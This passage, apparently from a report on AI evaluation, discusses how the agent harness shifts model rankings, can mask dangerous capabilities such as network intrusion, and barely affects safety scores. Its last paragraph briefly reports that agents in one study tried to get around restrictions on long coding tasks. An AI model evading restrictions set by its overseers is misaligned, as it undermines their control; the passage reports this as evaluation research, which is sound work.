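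Evaluators often compare models by running them all in the same harness. The Center for AI Safety, for instance, uses a uniform setup for its public dashboard, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. This removes one source of unfairness but can introduce another, because the harness may suit some models better than others. In the example at the start of this section, an evaluator would rank GLM far above Qwen with SWE-agent but far below it with OpenHands. Such reversals may be uncommon. Starace cites a study of 33 harnesses in which the models' scores shifted but their order stayed stable.

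The problem is more serious when an evaluation is meant to show that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network. A failed attempt may mean the model lacks the skill, or only that it called a missing tool or reached an output limit. In *Pairing Matters*, 7.5% of failed attempts ended because the exchange between model and harness broke down, and another 35.1% because the agent got stuck or hit a limit. Evaluators can check failed attempts for such causes, fix any they find and test again before concluding the model lacks the ability.

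They can also try several harnesses and report the best result. The best of several noisy scores is usually too high, so they need to measure the winning harness again on new attempts. Someone may still build a better harness later. Lin and colleagues' search took less than a day and a half, so a user could plausibly improve a model's performance after its release without access to its weights. A safety decision that depends on a model staying below some level of ability therefore needs a margin for better harnesses.

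Safety test results may be less sensitive to the harness. Starace cites a study of six leading models in four configurations, which found that the harness had little effect on measured safety as long as the evaluation format stayed the same. That result may not extend to long coding tasks, where Chen and colleagues' agents tried to get around restrictions less often once the harness let them ask for help.
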